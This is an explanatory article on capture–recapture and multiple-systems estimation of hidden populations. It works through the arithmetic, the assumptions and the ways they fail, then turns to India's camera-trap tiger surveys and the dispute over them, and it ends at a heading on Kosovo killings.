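# Capture–recapture and multiple-systems estimation of hidden populations

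## How two overlapping samples give the size of a population

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. An investigator takes two or more separate samples, counts the members that appear in more than one, and uses that overlap to estimate how many appear in none. Biologists developed the method for fish, birds and mammals, which they catch, mark, release and catch again. Public health researchers, census offices and human rights groups apply the same arithmetic to people, usually with existing records, such as a police file and a charity's case file, in place of rounds of trapping. Any such incomplete record of members is called a list. Capture–recapture from two or more existing lists is called multiple-systems estimation; the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* also gives "dual-system" and "dual-list"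 as the usual names in work on human populations.

### From the overlap to the total

Suppose that an unknown number of people, N, sleep rough in a city. A night shelter's register has 200 of their names, a street clinic's patient file has 150, and 30 names appear in both, so one in five of the clinic's patients is on the shelter's register. If the clinic's patients are a fair cross-section of everyone sleeping rough, then about one in five of all rough sleepers should be on the register too. The register's 200 names would then be about one fifth of N, so N would be about 1,000.

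In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the two lists and m for the number of members on both, the reasoning is that the marked share of the second sample should roughly equal the marked share of the population:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

and therefore

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The hat marks an estimate. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, and nearly all the more elaborate methods in the field correct or extend it.

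The formula can also be derived from probabilities, which makes it easier to see how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose each person has a probability p₁ of being on the shelter's register and p₂ of being in the clinic's file. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is p₁ × p₂, and the expected overlap is N × p₁ × p₂. In *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, a monograph mainly for fisheries managers, Schwarz (2025) uses the lists to estimate p₁ as m/n₂ and p₂ as m/n₁. Here the estimates are 20% for the shelter and 15% for the clinic, and 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 gives the 30 shared names.

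The two lists together contain 320 different people (200 plus 150, less the 30 counted twice). The other 680 people in the estimate are the dark figure, the members who appear on neither list. Neither organisation has met these people, who make up more than two thirds of the estimate, and the evidence for them is the 30 names the lists share. One fewer shared name would raise the estimate to 1,034.

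### Chance error and Chapman's correction

Even with faultless lists, the overlap m varies by chance. Two random lists of 200 and 150 names from a population of 1,000 share 30 names on average, but a particular pair could easily share 25 or 35. With 25 the estimate is 1,200, which is 200 too high, and with 35 it is 857, which is 143 too low. Because the formula divides by m, a shortfall in m raises the estimate more than an equal excess lowers it, so the estimate is too high on average. This bias grows as the lists get smaller, and if two small lists share no names, the formula gives infinity.

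Douglas Chapman, a statistician, proposed the standard remedy in 1951:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

For the rough sleepers this is 201 × 151 / 31 − 1, or 978. One can read the formula as adding one imaginary person to both lists, computing the ordinary estimate, and then subtracting that person. Norman Bailey published a slightly different correction in the same year, but Chapman's became the usual choice, according to *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023). Chapman also proved that no estimator can be unbiased for every possible population size and pair of sample sizes, according to *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018). Schwarz cites a rule of thumb from earlier work that the remaining bias is negligible when there are more than seven recaptures.

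Chapman's estimate comes with a variance,

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)],

which here is 201 × 151 × 170 × 120 / (31² × 32), or about 20,134. Its square root, the standard error, is about 142. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,256. Schwarz advises against this symmetric interval, partly because the estimates have a long tail on the high side, and computes the interval on the logarithm of N̂ instead. That moves the range up, to about 736 to 1,300.

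The width of the interval depends mostly on the size of the overlap, m. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly one over the square root of m. An interval extending two standard errors either side therefore needs about 16 recaptures for ±50%, 64 for ±25% and 400 for ±10%. *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, a textbook for ecologists, describes a simulated population of 1,000 animals, 400 of them marked, in which the second sample was repeated 500 times. With second samples of 50 animals, all but 13 of the estimates fell between 705 and 1,570. With second samples of 400, all but 22 fell between 910 and 1,105.

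These intervals account only for chance variation in sampling. Schwarz warns that in most studies, the errors from failed assumptions will probably be an order of magnitude larger than any difference between versions of the formula.

### From London's population to duck bands

The idea is much older than the names attached to it. John Graunt used something like it to estimate the population of London in the early 1660s. Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to France in 1802, and *Introduction to the handbook* (Manly, McDonald and Amstrup, 2005) sets out his calculation. Registers gave about 1,000,000 births a year in the whole country, and these newborns were his marked individuals. In a sample of communities with reliable mayors, he found 71,866 births a year among 2,037,615 inhabitants, a ratio of 0.0353. Dividing one million by this ratio gave a population of about 28.3 million. The Belgian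 statistician Adolphe Quetelet argued for taking censuses this way but gave up the plan after Baron de Keverberg questioned its assumptions (Binette and Steorts, 2021, *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*), and much the same dispute has recurred ever since.

Textbooks credit the first ecological use of the method to C. G. J. Petersen, a Danish fisheries biologist who marked plaice in the 1890s. It is less certain that he ever used the estimator named after him. Goudie and Goudie (2007), in *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, examined the claim that he did not, and traced the modern use to the early twentieth century, when it grew out of a measure of fishing intensity. Knut Dahl, who counted trout in small Norwegian lakes, credited Petersen with the idea in a passage that *A Note on the History of Mark-Recapture Population Estimates* (1965) quotes. In one lake,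 Dahl clipped the fins of 109 trout, later caught 177, and found 57 clipped fish among them, which gives an estimate of about 338 trout in the lake.

Frederick Lincoln, of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey, arrived at the same calculation through duck hunting. In *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns* (1930), he used the ducks his colleagues had banded as one sample and the ducks hunters shot as the other. If 5,000 ducks carry bands and hunters send back 600 of those bands the next season, the hunters have shot 12% of the banded ducks. If the roughly 5,000,000 ducks they shot in all were also 12% of the total, the continent held about 42,000,000. Researchers still use the method for waterfowl. Alisauskas, Arnold and colleagues (2014), in *Lincoln estimates of mallard (Anas platyrhynchos) abundance in North America*, treat it as an alternative to the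 aerial surveys that have covered mallards every spring since 1955.

For human records, the usual starting point is a 1949 article by C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming on births, deaths and the completeness of registration. The All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Calcutta, where Chandra Sekar had been professor of biostatistics, describes the technique as a comparison of two systems, such as a sample survey and a civil register. A researcher who asks households about recent births and then looks for those births in the register can use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many births both missed. Matching names across the lists replaces physical marking, such as banding.

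### When one list feeds the other

The estimate of 1,000 depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail in a characteristic way. One is independence, which means that being on one list does not change the chance of being on another. This assumption justifies multiplying p₁ by p₂.

Suppose the shelter's staff send their guests to the clinic. The population is still 1,000 and the lists still have 200 and 150 names, but now 60 people are on both. A person on the shelter's register has a 30% chance of being in the clinic's file (60 of 200), while anyone else has about an 11% chance (90 of 800). The estimate falls to 200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

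| People on | Independent lists | Shelter refers guests to clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 30 | 60 |
| Shelter's register only | 170 | 140 |
| Clinic's file only | 120 | 90 |
| Neither list (the dark figure) | 680 | 710 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 500 |

The true dark figure rises only slightly, from 680 to 710, but the estimate falls to 210 because the investigator takes the large overlap as a sign that the lists cover most of the population.

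Dependence can also make people on one list less likely to appear on the other. If the shelter employs its own nurse, its guests have less reason to visit the clinic. If this reduces the number of shared names from 30 to 15, the estimate doubles to 2,000. Ecologists call animals that return for the bait trap-happy and those that keep away after a bad experience trap-shy. Trap-happy animals lower the estimate, and trap-shy animals raise it.

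Lincoln's own tables contained a case of positive dependence, though he did not call it that. Hunters across the continent returned 11.94% of the bands in the first season. They returned 24.22% of the bands from Browning, Illinois, because he had banded ducks there during the shooting season, in the middle of a major hunting area, where the ducks were closer to the hunters. If hunters killed five million ducks, as he supposed, the Browning rate would imply a population of about 21 million, compared with 42 million from the continental rate.

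This kind of dependence also arises in populations that aren't made up of people or animals. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) describes a search for a certain kind of market in a sample of 2,000, using two automatic classifiers, one matching keywords and the other meaning. The keyword classifier flagged 49 markets and the semantic classifier 56, and 30 markets were flagged by both. From these counts, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 91, with a standard error of 6.8. But a market that is easy for one classifier to detect tends to be easy for the other, which biases the estimate downward. The study therefore uses the estimate as a diagnostic of what the classifiers miss rather than as a total.

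### When some members are easier to find

Homogeneity is the assumption that all members of the population have the same chance of appearing on a given list. That chance can differ between lists without harming the estimate, as it did with 20% for the shelter and 15% for the clinic. The assumption fails in almost every real population, and this failure is called heterogeneity.

Take 1,000 people again. Half of them are well known to local services and have a 0.4 chance of being on each list. The other half keep to themselves and have a 0.1 chance. Nobody refers anybody: for any given person, being on one list has no effect on being on the other. Each list then has, on average, 200 names from the first half and 50 from the second, 250 in all. The expected overlap is 500 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 80 from the first half and 500 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 from the second. The estimate is

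250 × 250 / 85 ≈ 735.

The estimate misses more than a quarter of the population, even though the two organisations had no contact with each other. Well-known people make up much of both lists and produce most of the matches, so the clinic's patients over-represent the people whom the shelter also tends to meet and are no longer a cross-section of the population.

What matters is how the two chances vary together. If p₁ and p₂ differ from person to person, and E[·] stands for the average over the population, then the first list has about N × E[p₁] names, the second N × E[p₂], and the overlap is N × E[p₁p₂]. Putting these into the estimator gives

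estimate / N ≈ E[p₁] E[p₂] / E[p₁p₂].

Here both chances average 0.25. The product of the averages is 0.0625 and the average of the products is 0.085, so the ratio is 0.0625/0.085, or 0.735. The denominator exceeds the numerator by 0.0225, which is the covariance of the two chances, the standard measure of how far they rise and fall together. When the covariance is zero, the ratio is 1, whatever the chances are.

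Unevenness in only one list therefore does not distort the estimate. If the shelter's chances stay at 0.4 and 0.1 but the clinic reaches everyone with a chance of 0.25, the lists still have 250 names each, the expected overlap drops to 50 + 12.5 = 62.5, and the estimate is 250 × 250 / 62.5 = 1,000 again. This is why Schwarz counts the homogeneity assumption as met if either sample is even, and why he repeats the advice to use different methods for the two samples. Two samples taken with nets that miss small fish will share that bias, while a net sample and a hook sample may not. If the second list is more likely to include the people the first tends to miss, the estimate is too high instead of too low. For example, if the clinic has a 0.1 chance of reaching each person in the well-known half and a 0.4 chance for each person in the reclusive half, the expected overlap is 40 and the estimate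 is about 1,563.

If the trait that makes some people easier to find is recorded, the investigator can estimate the size of each group separately and add the results. Statisticians call this stratifying. In the original example, the well-known half gives 200 × 200 / 80 = 500 and the reclusive half gives 50 × 50 / 5 = 500, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. Often, however, the trait is not recorded. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) gives an example involving surveys that recruit people through their acquaintances. Someone with many friends is more likely to enter such a survey and, in theory, also more likely to catch a transmissible disease and so enter a medical register. Few medical registers would record how many friends a person has.

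In the extreme case, some members may have no chance of capture. If the reclusive half never used the shelter or the clinic, the estimate would be about 500, the number of people who could have appeared on the lists, and its standard error would be acceptably small. A capture–recapture study always estimates only the population that its lists can reach.

### When members come and go

Closure is the assumption that nobody enters or leaves the population between samples. A study of dead people meets it automatically, as *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* notes. Trapping over a few nights comes close to meeting it, but lists that organisations compile over months or years often do not.

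Suppose the shelter's register dates from January and the clinic's file from June. In between, 300 of the 1,000 rough sleepers move away and 300 new ones arrive, so the total is 1,000 on both dates. Of the 200 people on the register, 140 (70%) are still in the city in June. The clinic sees 150 people (15% of the June population), including 21 (15%) of those 140. The estimate is 200 × 150 / 21 ≈ 1,429, although the city never had more than 1,000 rough sleepers at once.

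A short rule covers this and the simpler cases. Let N₂ be the size of the population at the second sample and s the share of marked members who remain. The marked share of the later population is then n₁ × s / N₂, the second sample should show the same share, and so

n₁ × n₂ / m ≈ N₂ / s.

In the example, that is 1,000 / 0.7, or about 1,429. If 300 people leave and nobody arrives, N₂ is 700 and s is 0.7, so the estimate is 1,000, which is correct for January. If 300 arrive and nobody leaves, N₂ is 1,300 and s is 1, so the estimate is 1,300, which is correct for June. The estimate is therefore usable when people only leave or only arrive, as long as one knows which date it applies to and, in the case of departures, marked and unmarked members leave at the same rate. When people both leave and arrive, the estimate fits neither date. It even exceeds the 1,300 different people who slept rough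 in the city between January and June, so it only loosely fits Schwarz's interpretation of an equivalent formula as giving the number of animals alive at any point during the study.

Turnover among marked people affects the estimate most. If shelter guests are more mobile than the rest of the population, and only half of those on the register remain in June while the population stays at 1,000, the estimate is 2,000.

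### When matches go wrong

Matching, also called record linkage, means deciding which records on different lists refer to the same member of the population. It is nearly trivial when animals carry numbered metal bands. For people, it can mean comparing misspelt names, approximate ages and aliases. The method requires every match to be correct and no true match to be missed.

If the investigator misses a third of the 30 true matches, m is 20 and the estimate is 200 × 150 / 20 = 1,500. Finding only a share r of the matches multiplies the estimate by 1/r. False matches lower the estimate. If the investigator finds all 30 true matches but also mistakes ten pairs of different people for the same person, m is 40 and the estimate is 750. Strict matching rules therefore tend to produce larger estimates than lenient ones. In field studies of hidden groups, researchers sometimes avoid using names by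 handing out a memorable object, such as a bright bracelet or an unusual key chain, and asking about it in a second round. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes software for such studies, gives the matching assumption as the requirement that nobody lose the object or mistake another for it.

Missed matches can at least be measured. Schwarz describes a salmon survey in which crews tagged 1,510 fish and later examined 45,595 carcasses on the river banks, where they found 279 tags. That gives an estimate of about 247,000 fish. A second team rechecked 8,462 of the carcasses recorded as untagged and found six tags. If the same rate held for all the carcasses recorded as untagged, the first team had found about 90% of the tags present, and the estimate falls to about 221,000. Researchers who link human records can similarly check a sample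 of pairs by hand if they have access to the names. The French study of homeless deaths relied on an anonymised death register, so its matches could hardly be assessed.

Lincoln knew that many hunters would report neither their bags nor the bands they found, and hoped that the two omissions would balance. They balance only if hunters report the same fraction of each. If hunters report half of their ducks and half of their bands, for example, n₂ and m both halve and the estimate does not change. If they report a smaller fraction of bands than of ducks, the estimate is too high.

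### What a third list adds

All four failures affect the estimate through the overlap, and they can cancel each other out. If referrals double the true overlap to 60 and careless matching then misses half of it, m is back at 30 and the estimate is 1,000, which is correct only by accident. Two lists yield three numbers (n₁, n₂ and m), and the estimator uses all three, leaving none to check the estimate against. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* states that an investigator with two sources cannot test whether they are independent, and needs a third to do so.

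In the earlier example where the shelter refers its guests to the clinic, the two lists gave an estimate of 500 instead of 1,000. Suppose a soup kitchen also has a list of 100 names, a random tenth of the population, and shares 20 names with the shelter and 15 with the clinic. The shelter and soup kitchen lists give 200 × 100 / 20 = 1,000, and the clinic and soup kitchen lists give 150 × 100 / 15 = 1,000. The shelter and clinic lists still give 500, which is out of line with the other two estimates.

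The third list also lets the investigator measure the dependence between the other two. Of the soup kitchen's 100 people, on average 6 are on both of the other lists, 14 are on only the shelter's, 9 are on only the clinic's, and 71 are on neither, so the number missed by both the shelter and the clinic is known within this group. The investigator can apply the estimator to the shelter and clinic lists within the group as if its total were unknown. The estimate is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50, and comparing it with the true total of 100 shows that the two lists are dependent and how strongly.

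*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* compared three lists of breast cancer patients: a pathology registry, cases that doctors had discussed at team meetings, and cases from a screening programme. The estimated total was 814 patients from the registry and meetings, 766 from the registry and screening, and 958 from the meetings and screening. A test that used the registry as the third list confirmed that the meetings and screening lists shared fewer patients than independent lists would. The researchers merged those two lists, compared the result with the registry, and estimated a total of 803. Merging is the simplest way to handle dependence between lists. With three or more lists, one can also keep them separate and fit a model with terms for the dependence between particular pairs.

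The gain from a third list is limited by whom that list reaches. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France, notes that even a three-list analysis has to assume independence at the highest order, meaning roughly that the association between two lists is the same among people on the third list as among people off it. The soup kitchen met this condition because its list was a random tenth of everyone. Suppose instead that the soup kitchen, the shelter and the clinic each have a 0.4 chance of listing each member of the well-known half and a 0.1 chance of listing each member of the reclusive half. Every pair of lists then gives an estimate of 735, so the three estimates agree even though they are 26% too low. The check inside the soup kitchen's list reveals only part of the error, since the shelter and clinic lists give an estimate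 of about 222 for its 250 clients, which is 11% too low.

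## Counting tigers with camera traps

Biologists who design their own samples can take many more than three, spread them evenly over the study area and finish within a few weeks, before many animals have died, given birth or moved away. India's national tiger survey is an unusually large example. The government's National Tiger Conservation Authority runs it every four years with the Wildlife Institute of India and the state forest departments. The survey has increasingly relied on camera traps, which take a picture whenever an animal passes.

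### Stripes as marks

No two tigers have the same stripes, so a clear photograph can identify a tiger without anyone having to catch and band it. A tiger's left and right flanks also differ, so survey teams set cameras in pairs, one on each side of a trail. *Status of tigers, co-predators and prey in India, 2022* (Qureshi, Jhala and colleagues, 2023) reports that the latest survey with published results had cameras at 32,803 locations. Each two-square-kilometre cell of the sampled forest had at least one pair, at a spot field staff chose after searching for tiger signs. The cameras usually ran for 25 to 45 days at each site. They took about 47 million pictures, of which 97,399 showed tigers.

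Software sorts the pictures by species and then helps match the tigers. An analyst marks reference points on the animal's shoulder, hip and tail, and the program fits a three-dimensional model of the body to correct for the camera's angle. It then extracts the stripe pattern, compares it with several thousand stored images and lists a few likely matches for a person to choose from. The teams identify tigers within each site first and then compare neighbouring sites, so they count a tiger only once if it walks from one reserve to another.

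If an analyst fails to recognise a known tiger, the survey counts it as a new animal. In *How “science” can facilitate the politicization of charismatic megafauna counts*, a critique of the Indian surveys, Gopalaswamy, Elliot and colleagues (2022) cite a press investigation that found basic identification errors in the report on the 2014 survey.

Once the team has identified the tigers, each animal has a capture history, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per night. A tiger photographed on the second and fifth of five nights has the history 01001. The dark figure is the number of tigers with the unobservable history 00000.

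### Models for repeated nights

David Otis and colleagues set out the standard family of models for capture histories in 1978. The models all assume closure but differ in how the chance of capture may vary.

The simplest model, M₀, assumes that every animal has the same probability p of being photographed each night. The probability that an animal is never photographed in K nights is (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 0.05 and the cameras run for 40 nights, this is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A survey that photographed 87 tigers would therefore have missed about 13, giving an estimate of 100. Investigators do not know p in advance, but they can estimate it from the number of repeat sightings.

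In the model Mₜ, the chance may differ between nights, for example because rain keeps tigers off the trails, but on any one night it is the same for all of them. Let nⱼ be the number of tigers seen on night j and S the number of different tigers seen in the whole survey. The estimate is then, to a close approximation, the value of N that satisfies

1 − S/N = (1 − n₁/N)(1 − n₂/N) … (1 − n_K/N).

The left side is the share of the population that nobody saw, and the right side is the probability of escaping detection every night. With two occasions, the equation gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. In the shelter and clinic example, both sides equal 0.68.

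In the model M_h, the chance of capture varies from animal to animal, since a male that patrols long stretches of trail will pass more cameras than a female that stays close to her cubs. Ignoring such differences usually makes the estimate too low, as with two lists. To allow for these differences, the investigator has to assume how the chances vary across the population, such as by two classes of animal or a smooth curve, and assumptions that fit the capture histories about equally well can give different totals. In the model M_b, an animal's chance of capture changes after its first capture, as it does for trap-happy and trap-shy animals.

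### Chao's lower bound

Anne Chao, a statistician, found a way to get something useful from the histories without assuming a particular pattern of differences between animals. Her formula gives a minimum for the population:

S + f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where f₁ is the number of animals seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If a survey photographs 60 tigers, 30 of them once and 15 twice, the minimum is 60 + 900/30 = 90. At least 30 tigers, on this estimate, passed no camera at all.

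The formula relies on the animals seen once or twice because they have most in common with those never seen. When there are many nights and the chance on each is small, the number of times a given tiger appears follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ. If all N tigers have the same λ, the expected numbers are

- never seen: N e^(−λ)
- seen once: N λ e^(−λ)
- seen twice: N λ² e^(−λ) / 2

Squaring the second line and dividing by twice the third leaves N e^(−λ), which is the first line. With equal chances, then, f₁²/(2f₂) estimates the dark figure itself. When λ differs between animals, each line becomes an average over the population, and a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

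(E[λ e^(−λ)])² ≤ E[e^(−λ)] × E[λ² e^(−λ)].

If f₁ and f₂ are the expected numbers of tigers photographed exactly once and exactly twice, then f₁² is at most 2f₂ times the expected number never photographed. That number is therefore at least f₁²/(2f₂), however much the tigers differ in their chance of being photographed. No similar formula gives a maximum, because a group of extremely shy tigers would hardly change the counts.

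Suppose that, of the other 15 tigers in the example, eight appeared three times, four appeared four times and three appeared five times. That makes 115 sightings of 60 tigers. A model in which every tiger is equally likely to be photographed gives a total of about 78, which is below Chao's minimum of 90. Under that model, about 26 tigers would be seen once and 19 twice, but the survey found 30 and 15. Such a gap could arise by chance in a sample this small, but having some tigers that are harder to photograph than others would shift the counts in the same direction.

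The bound holds for expected counts, so chance can push the figure from a particular survey above the true population. Mistaken identities also push it up. Suppose five of the 30 tigers seen once were poor pictures of tigers already photographed three or more times. The survey then saw 55 tigers, 25 of them once, and the minimum is 55 + 625/30, or about 76, which is 14 lower than the estimate with the five errors.

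### From a total to a density

Counting the tigers in a forest requires a boundary, and often there is no clear one. Tigers that live near the edge of the camera grid spend part of their time outside it, so the number counted as part of the study area depends on where the investigator sets the boundary. Researchers used to add a strip around the cameras and divide the estimated number of tigers by the enlarged area to get a density, but the width of the strip depended partly on judgement.

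Spatial capture–recapture solves this by using the location of each picture as well as its date. The model gives every tiger an activity centre, a point around which the animal moves during the survey. It then assumes that the chance of a picture falls with the distance d between this centre and the camera, commonly as

p(d) = p₀ × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Here p₀ is the nightly chance that a camera at a tiger's activity centre photographs the tiger, and σ sets how quickly that chance falls with distance. With p₀ at 0.05 and σ at 2 km, the nightly chance is 3% at 2 km, 0.7% at 4 km and 0.06% at 6 km. Over 40 nights, a camera at the centre has an 87% chance of photographing the tiger, compared with 24% for one 4 km away and 2% for one 6 km away.

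Researchers infer the unobserved activity centres from the pictures. A tiger photographed only at three neighbouring cameras probably lives near those three. If the same tigers keep turning up at cameras 5 km apart, σ must be fairly large. To fit the model, researchers weight every possible position of each tiger's centre by how well it would explain that tiger's pictures, and find the values of p₀, σ and the density that make the whole set of histories most probable.

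The last step deals with the tigers that nobody photographed. For any point on the map, the model gives the chance that a tiger centred there would appear in at least one picture. This chance is close to one in the middle of a dense grid and falls to almost nothing well outside it. Adding it up over the landscape gives an effective sampled area, a, in which each square kilometre counts according to how well the cameras covered it. If the density is uniform, its estimate is

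D = S / a.

The investigator can then multiply the density by the area of any region to estimate how many tigers live there. They no longer have to count a tiger whose range only partly overlaps the grid as wholly inside or outside it.

*Status of tigers, copredator and prey in Tadoba Andhari Tiger Reserve* reports on a 2021 survey in central India. The team placed cameras in 621 cells of 2.01 square kilometres, about 1,248 square kilometres in all, and photographed 85 adult tigers. The team estimated the population at 86, with a standard error of 0.71. Dividing 86 by the area of the grid gives a density of 6.9 tigers per 100 square kilometres. The spatial model gave 6.31, which implies an effective area of about 1,350 square kilometres, somewhat larger than the grid.

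The standard error of the density was 0.70, or 11%, compared with less than 1% for the total. The total's small error would be expected if the cameras missed hardly any tigers in the reserve. The density describes an average rate, and the number of tigers settling in an area this size would vary by chance even in perfectly uniform forest. If they settled independently, the variation would be about the square root of 86, or 9 tigers, which alone is about 11%.

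Some tigers are easier to photograph than others partly because they live closer to the cameras, and the spatial model accounts for this. Differences due to sex, age or habits can remain. At Tadoba, the best-fitting spatial model also allowed for heterogeneity between animals.

### From the camera sites to the whole country

Cameras do not cover all of India's tiger forest. To fill the gaps, forest staff walked more than 640,000 km, recording tiger signs, prey animals and human disturbance, and analysts added satellite data on vegetation, night lights and similar features. The spatial model relates tiger density to these measurements within the camera areas. The team uses that relationship to predict density in forests where staff found tiger signs but set no cameras. *Status of Tigers in India* (Qureshi, Jhala and colleagues, 2023), an earlier summary of the same survey, describes this approach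 as derived from double sampling, which calibrates a cheap measurement taken everywhere against an expensive one taken at some of the sites.

The survey produced three national figures for 2022. The teams photographed 3,080 different tigers over a year old. Conventional, non-spatial capture–recapture gave an estimate of 3,167 for the camera areas, the figure the prime minister announced. The spatial model, applied to all the forest with tigers, gave an estimate of 3,682, with a standard error of 243.

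| Landscape | Photographed | Estimate for camera areas | Estimate for all tiger forest (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shivalik Hills and Gangetic Plains | 804 | 816 | 819 (43) |
| Central India and Eastern Ghats | 1,161 | 1,175 | 1,439 (125) |
| Western Ghats | 824 | 877 | 1,087 (66) |
| North East Hills and Brahmaputra Plains | 194 | 199 | 236 (35) |
| Sundarbans | 100 | 100 | 101 (10) |
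| India | 3,080 | 3,167 | 3,682 (243) |

The first column adds up to 3,083 because it counts three tigers twice, as they appeared in two landscapes. The two national estimates differ by 515 tigers, or 14% of the larger estimate, and central India and the Western Ghats account for 474 of them. In the Shivalik Hills and the Sundarbans, the spatial model adds almost no tigers to the estimate for the camera areas.

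Qureshi and colleagues print the range 3,167 to 3,925 beside the national total in a short brochure on the results. The upper end is one standard error above the estimate and the lower end is the figure for the camera areas, so this is not a 95% interval, though a reader could easily take it for one. In a factsheet, the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, calls 3,925 the upper limit of the population, but even if the model were exactly right, there would be about a one in six chance that the number was higher. A 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would run from roughly 3,206 to 4,158.

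India has not published a newer national estimate. The government postponed its planned 2026 estimate by a year, according to Down To Earth's *Two-thirds of India’s 58 tiger reserves have either declining prey base*. Khanna (2026) reported in October, in *Karnataka’s tiger count nears 700, up from 563*, that the state of Karnataka expected a large rise in the unreleased results. Nepal has published a figure of 429 tigers for 2026, up from 355 in 2022, according to IANS's *From 121 in 2009 to 429 in 2026, Nepal witnesses significant increase* (2026).

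### The dispute over extrapolation

Critics have long objected to extrapolating from the camera sites to the whole country. In May 2022, before the latest results, Gopalaswamy and colleagues questioned the official claim that India's tigers had doubled from 1,411 in 2006 to 2,967 in 2018. They argue that these estimates relied mainly on a calibration between tiger signs and tiger density, and that this relationship varies too much between places and years for results from one set of forests to predict density in another. If so, the true uncertainty is much larger than the published ranges.

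They also find the results biologically odd. Taken literally, the surveys implied that large numbers of tigers moved from marginal forests into the main breeding areas between 2006 and 2010, and back again by 2014. They recall that about 15 years earlier, a footprint count, the method used before the present surveys, had put the population at 3,642 while tigers had died out in two important reserves.

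The survey team had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, which Gopalaswamy and other colleagues had published in 2015. That paper used eight sites to show that tiger droppings did not track tiger density. Qureshi et al. (2019), in *Twisted tale of the tiger*, found that at three of the eight sites, droppings and density were measured between two and seven years apart, long enough for the number of tigers to change substantially. They also accused the critics of confusing the chance that a survey finds any tiger sign in an occupied place with the chance that it finds each individual sign. A survey that finds only one of ten signs still detects tigers, just as a survey that finds nine does, but it misses far more signs.

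Gopalaswamy and colleagues answer that the reply overlooked a known link between detection and abundance. If each of n tigers has a chance r of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, so the two probabilities are different but related.

The reply's other main point is about how much the national estimate depends on signs. Qureshi et al. say that signs were always used alongside measurements of prey, habitat and human disturbance. They also say that in 2014 capture–recapture in the camera areas accounted for 77% of the estimated 2,226 tigers, without any extrapolation. By 2022 that share had risen to 86%. Even with no extrapolation, the 2022 estimate would still be 3,167 tigers, provided that the photographs were matched correctly. The criticism is therefore now a much weaker objection to the size of the total.

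The criticism is stronger when applied to claims about change. Harihar et al. (2017) point out that the method changed between 2010 and 2014, and that without calibrating the old and new models against each other, nobody can separate real growth from the effect of the new method. The area surveyed also changed. For example, the 2006 survey left out the Sundarbans, which contributed 70 tigers to the 2010 total. Between 2018 and 2022, the number of tigers photographed rose by 25%, but the number of cameras also rose by 21%.

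The published errors alone make the latest increase uncertain. The ranges imply a standard error of about 370 for the 2018 estimate, compared with 243 for 2022. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the increase of 715 tigers has a standard error of about 444, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 155 to a rise of about 1,585. The increase since 2006 is more than six times its standard error, so sampling error cannot explain it, though changes in method and coverage may account for part of it.

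Gopalaswamy and colleagues recommend surveying the main breeding populations intensively at least once a year. Over larger areas, they recommend mapping where tigers live without estimating their numbers.

### When the population changes between surveys

Repeated surveys of one forest can show how many tigers survive from year to year and how many arrive, but closure no longer holds between surveys. The standard approach comes from George Jolly and George Seber, who each published a version in 1965. The main difficulty is estimating how many marked animals are still alive, because some of those missing from a survey have died and others are alive but were not photographed.

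Suppose a team photographs 100 tigers in the first year and 60 in the second, including 40 from the first year. Later surveys find 30 of those 60 again. They also find 20 tigers that the team photographed in the first year but missed in the second, so these 20 must have been alive in the second year. If living tigers missed in the second year have the same chance of being found later as those photographed that year, the 20 are half of the first-year tigers that were alive but missed. That makes 40 missed tigers, which, added to the 40 photographed again, means 80 of the original 100 were alive in the second year.

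This gives a survival rate of 80%. In the second year, the cameras photographed 40 of the 80 marked tigers still alive, or half. If they also photographed half of the unmarked ones, the 60 tigers photographed that year came from a population of 120. The Lincoln–Petersen estimator would have given 100 × 60 / 40 = 150, because it assumes all 100 marked tigers are still present.

The number of arrivals can be found by subtraction. If the same calculation for the third year gives a population of 130 and a survival rate of 75% since the second, then 90 of the second year's 120 tigers remained and 40 were new. The third-year estimates require a fourth survey because they also depend on later sightings. Tigers that died and tigers that left for good look the same in the data, so the survival rate is the share that survived and stayed. Arrivals also include both births and immigration.

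Investigators can also estimate a population by reducing it themselves. In the removal method, they catch animals, keep them out of the population and try again with the same effort. A fisheries team might net a closed stretch of stream twice, holding the first catch in a tank. If the first round catches 100 fish and the second 60, the second catch is 60% of the first. With an unchanged chance of capture, the number of fish available must also have dropped to 60%, so the 100 fish removed were 40% of the population, which gives 250. In symbols, with c₁ and c₂ for the two catches,

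N̂ = c₁² / (c₁ − c₂) = 100² / (100 − 60) = 250.

The method needs no marks or matching, but it depends on the difference between two catches that both vary by chance. A second catch of 50 would have given an estimate of 200, and a second catch of 70 would have given 333. If the second catch is as large as the first, the method gives no estimate. Less effort in the second round makes the population look smaller, because the investigator mistakes the smaller catch for a sign that few fish remain. Unequal chances of capture also make the estimate too low. If a stream holds 200 fish that the net catches half the time and 200 that hide under the banks and almost never enter it, the expected catches are about 100 and 50. The estimate is then 200 fish instead of 400.

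## Killings in Kosovo in 1999 and the model for several lists

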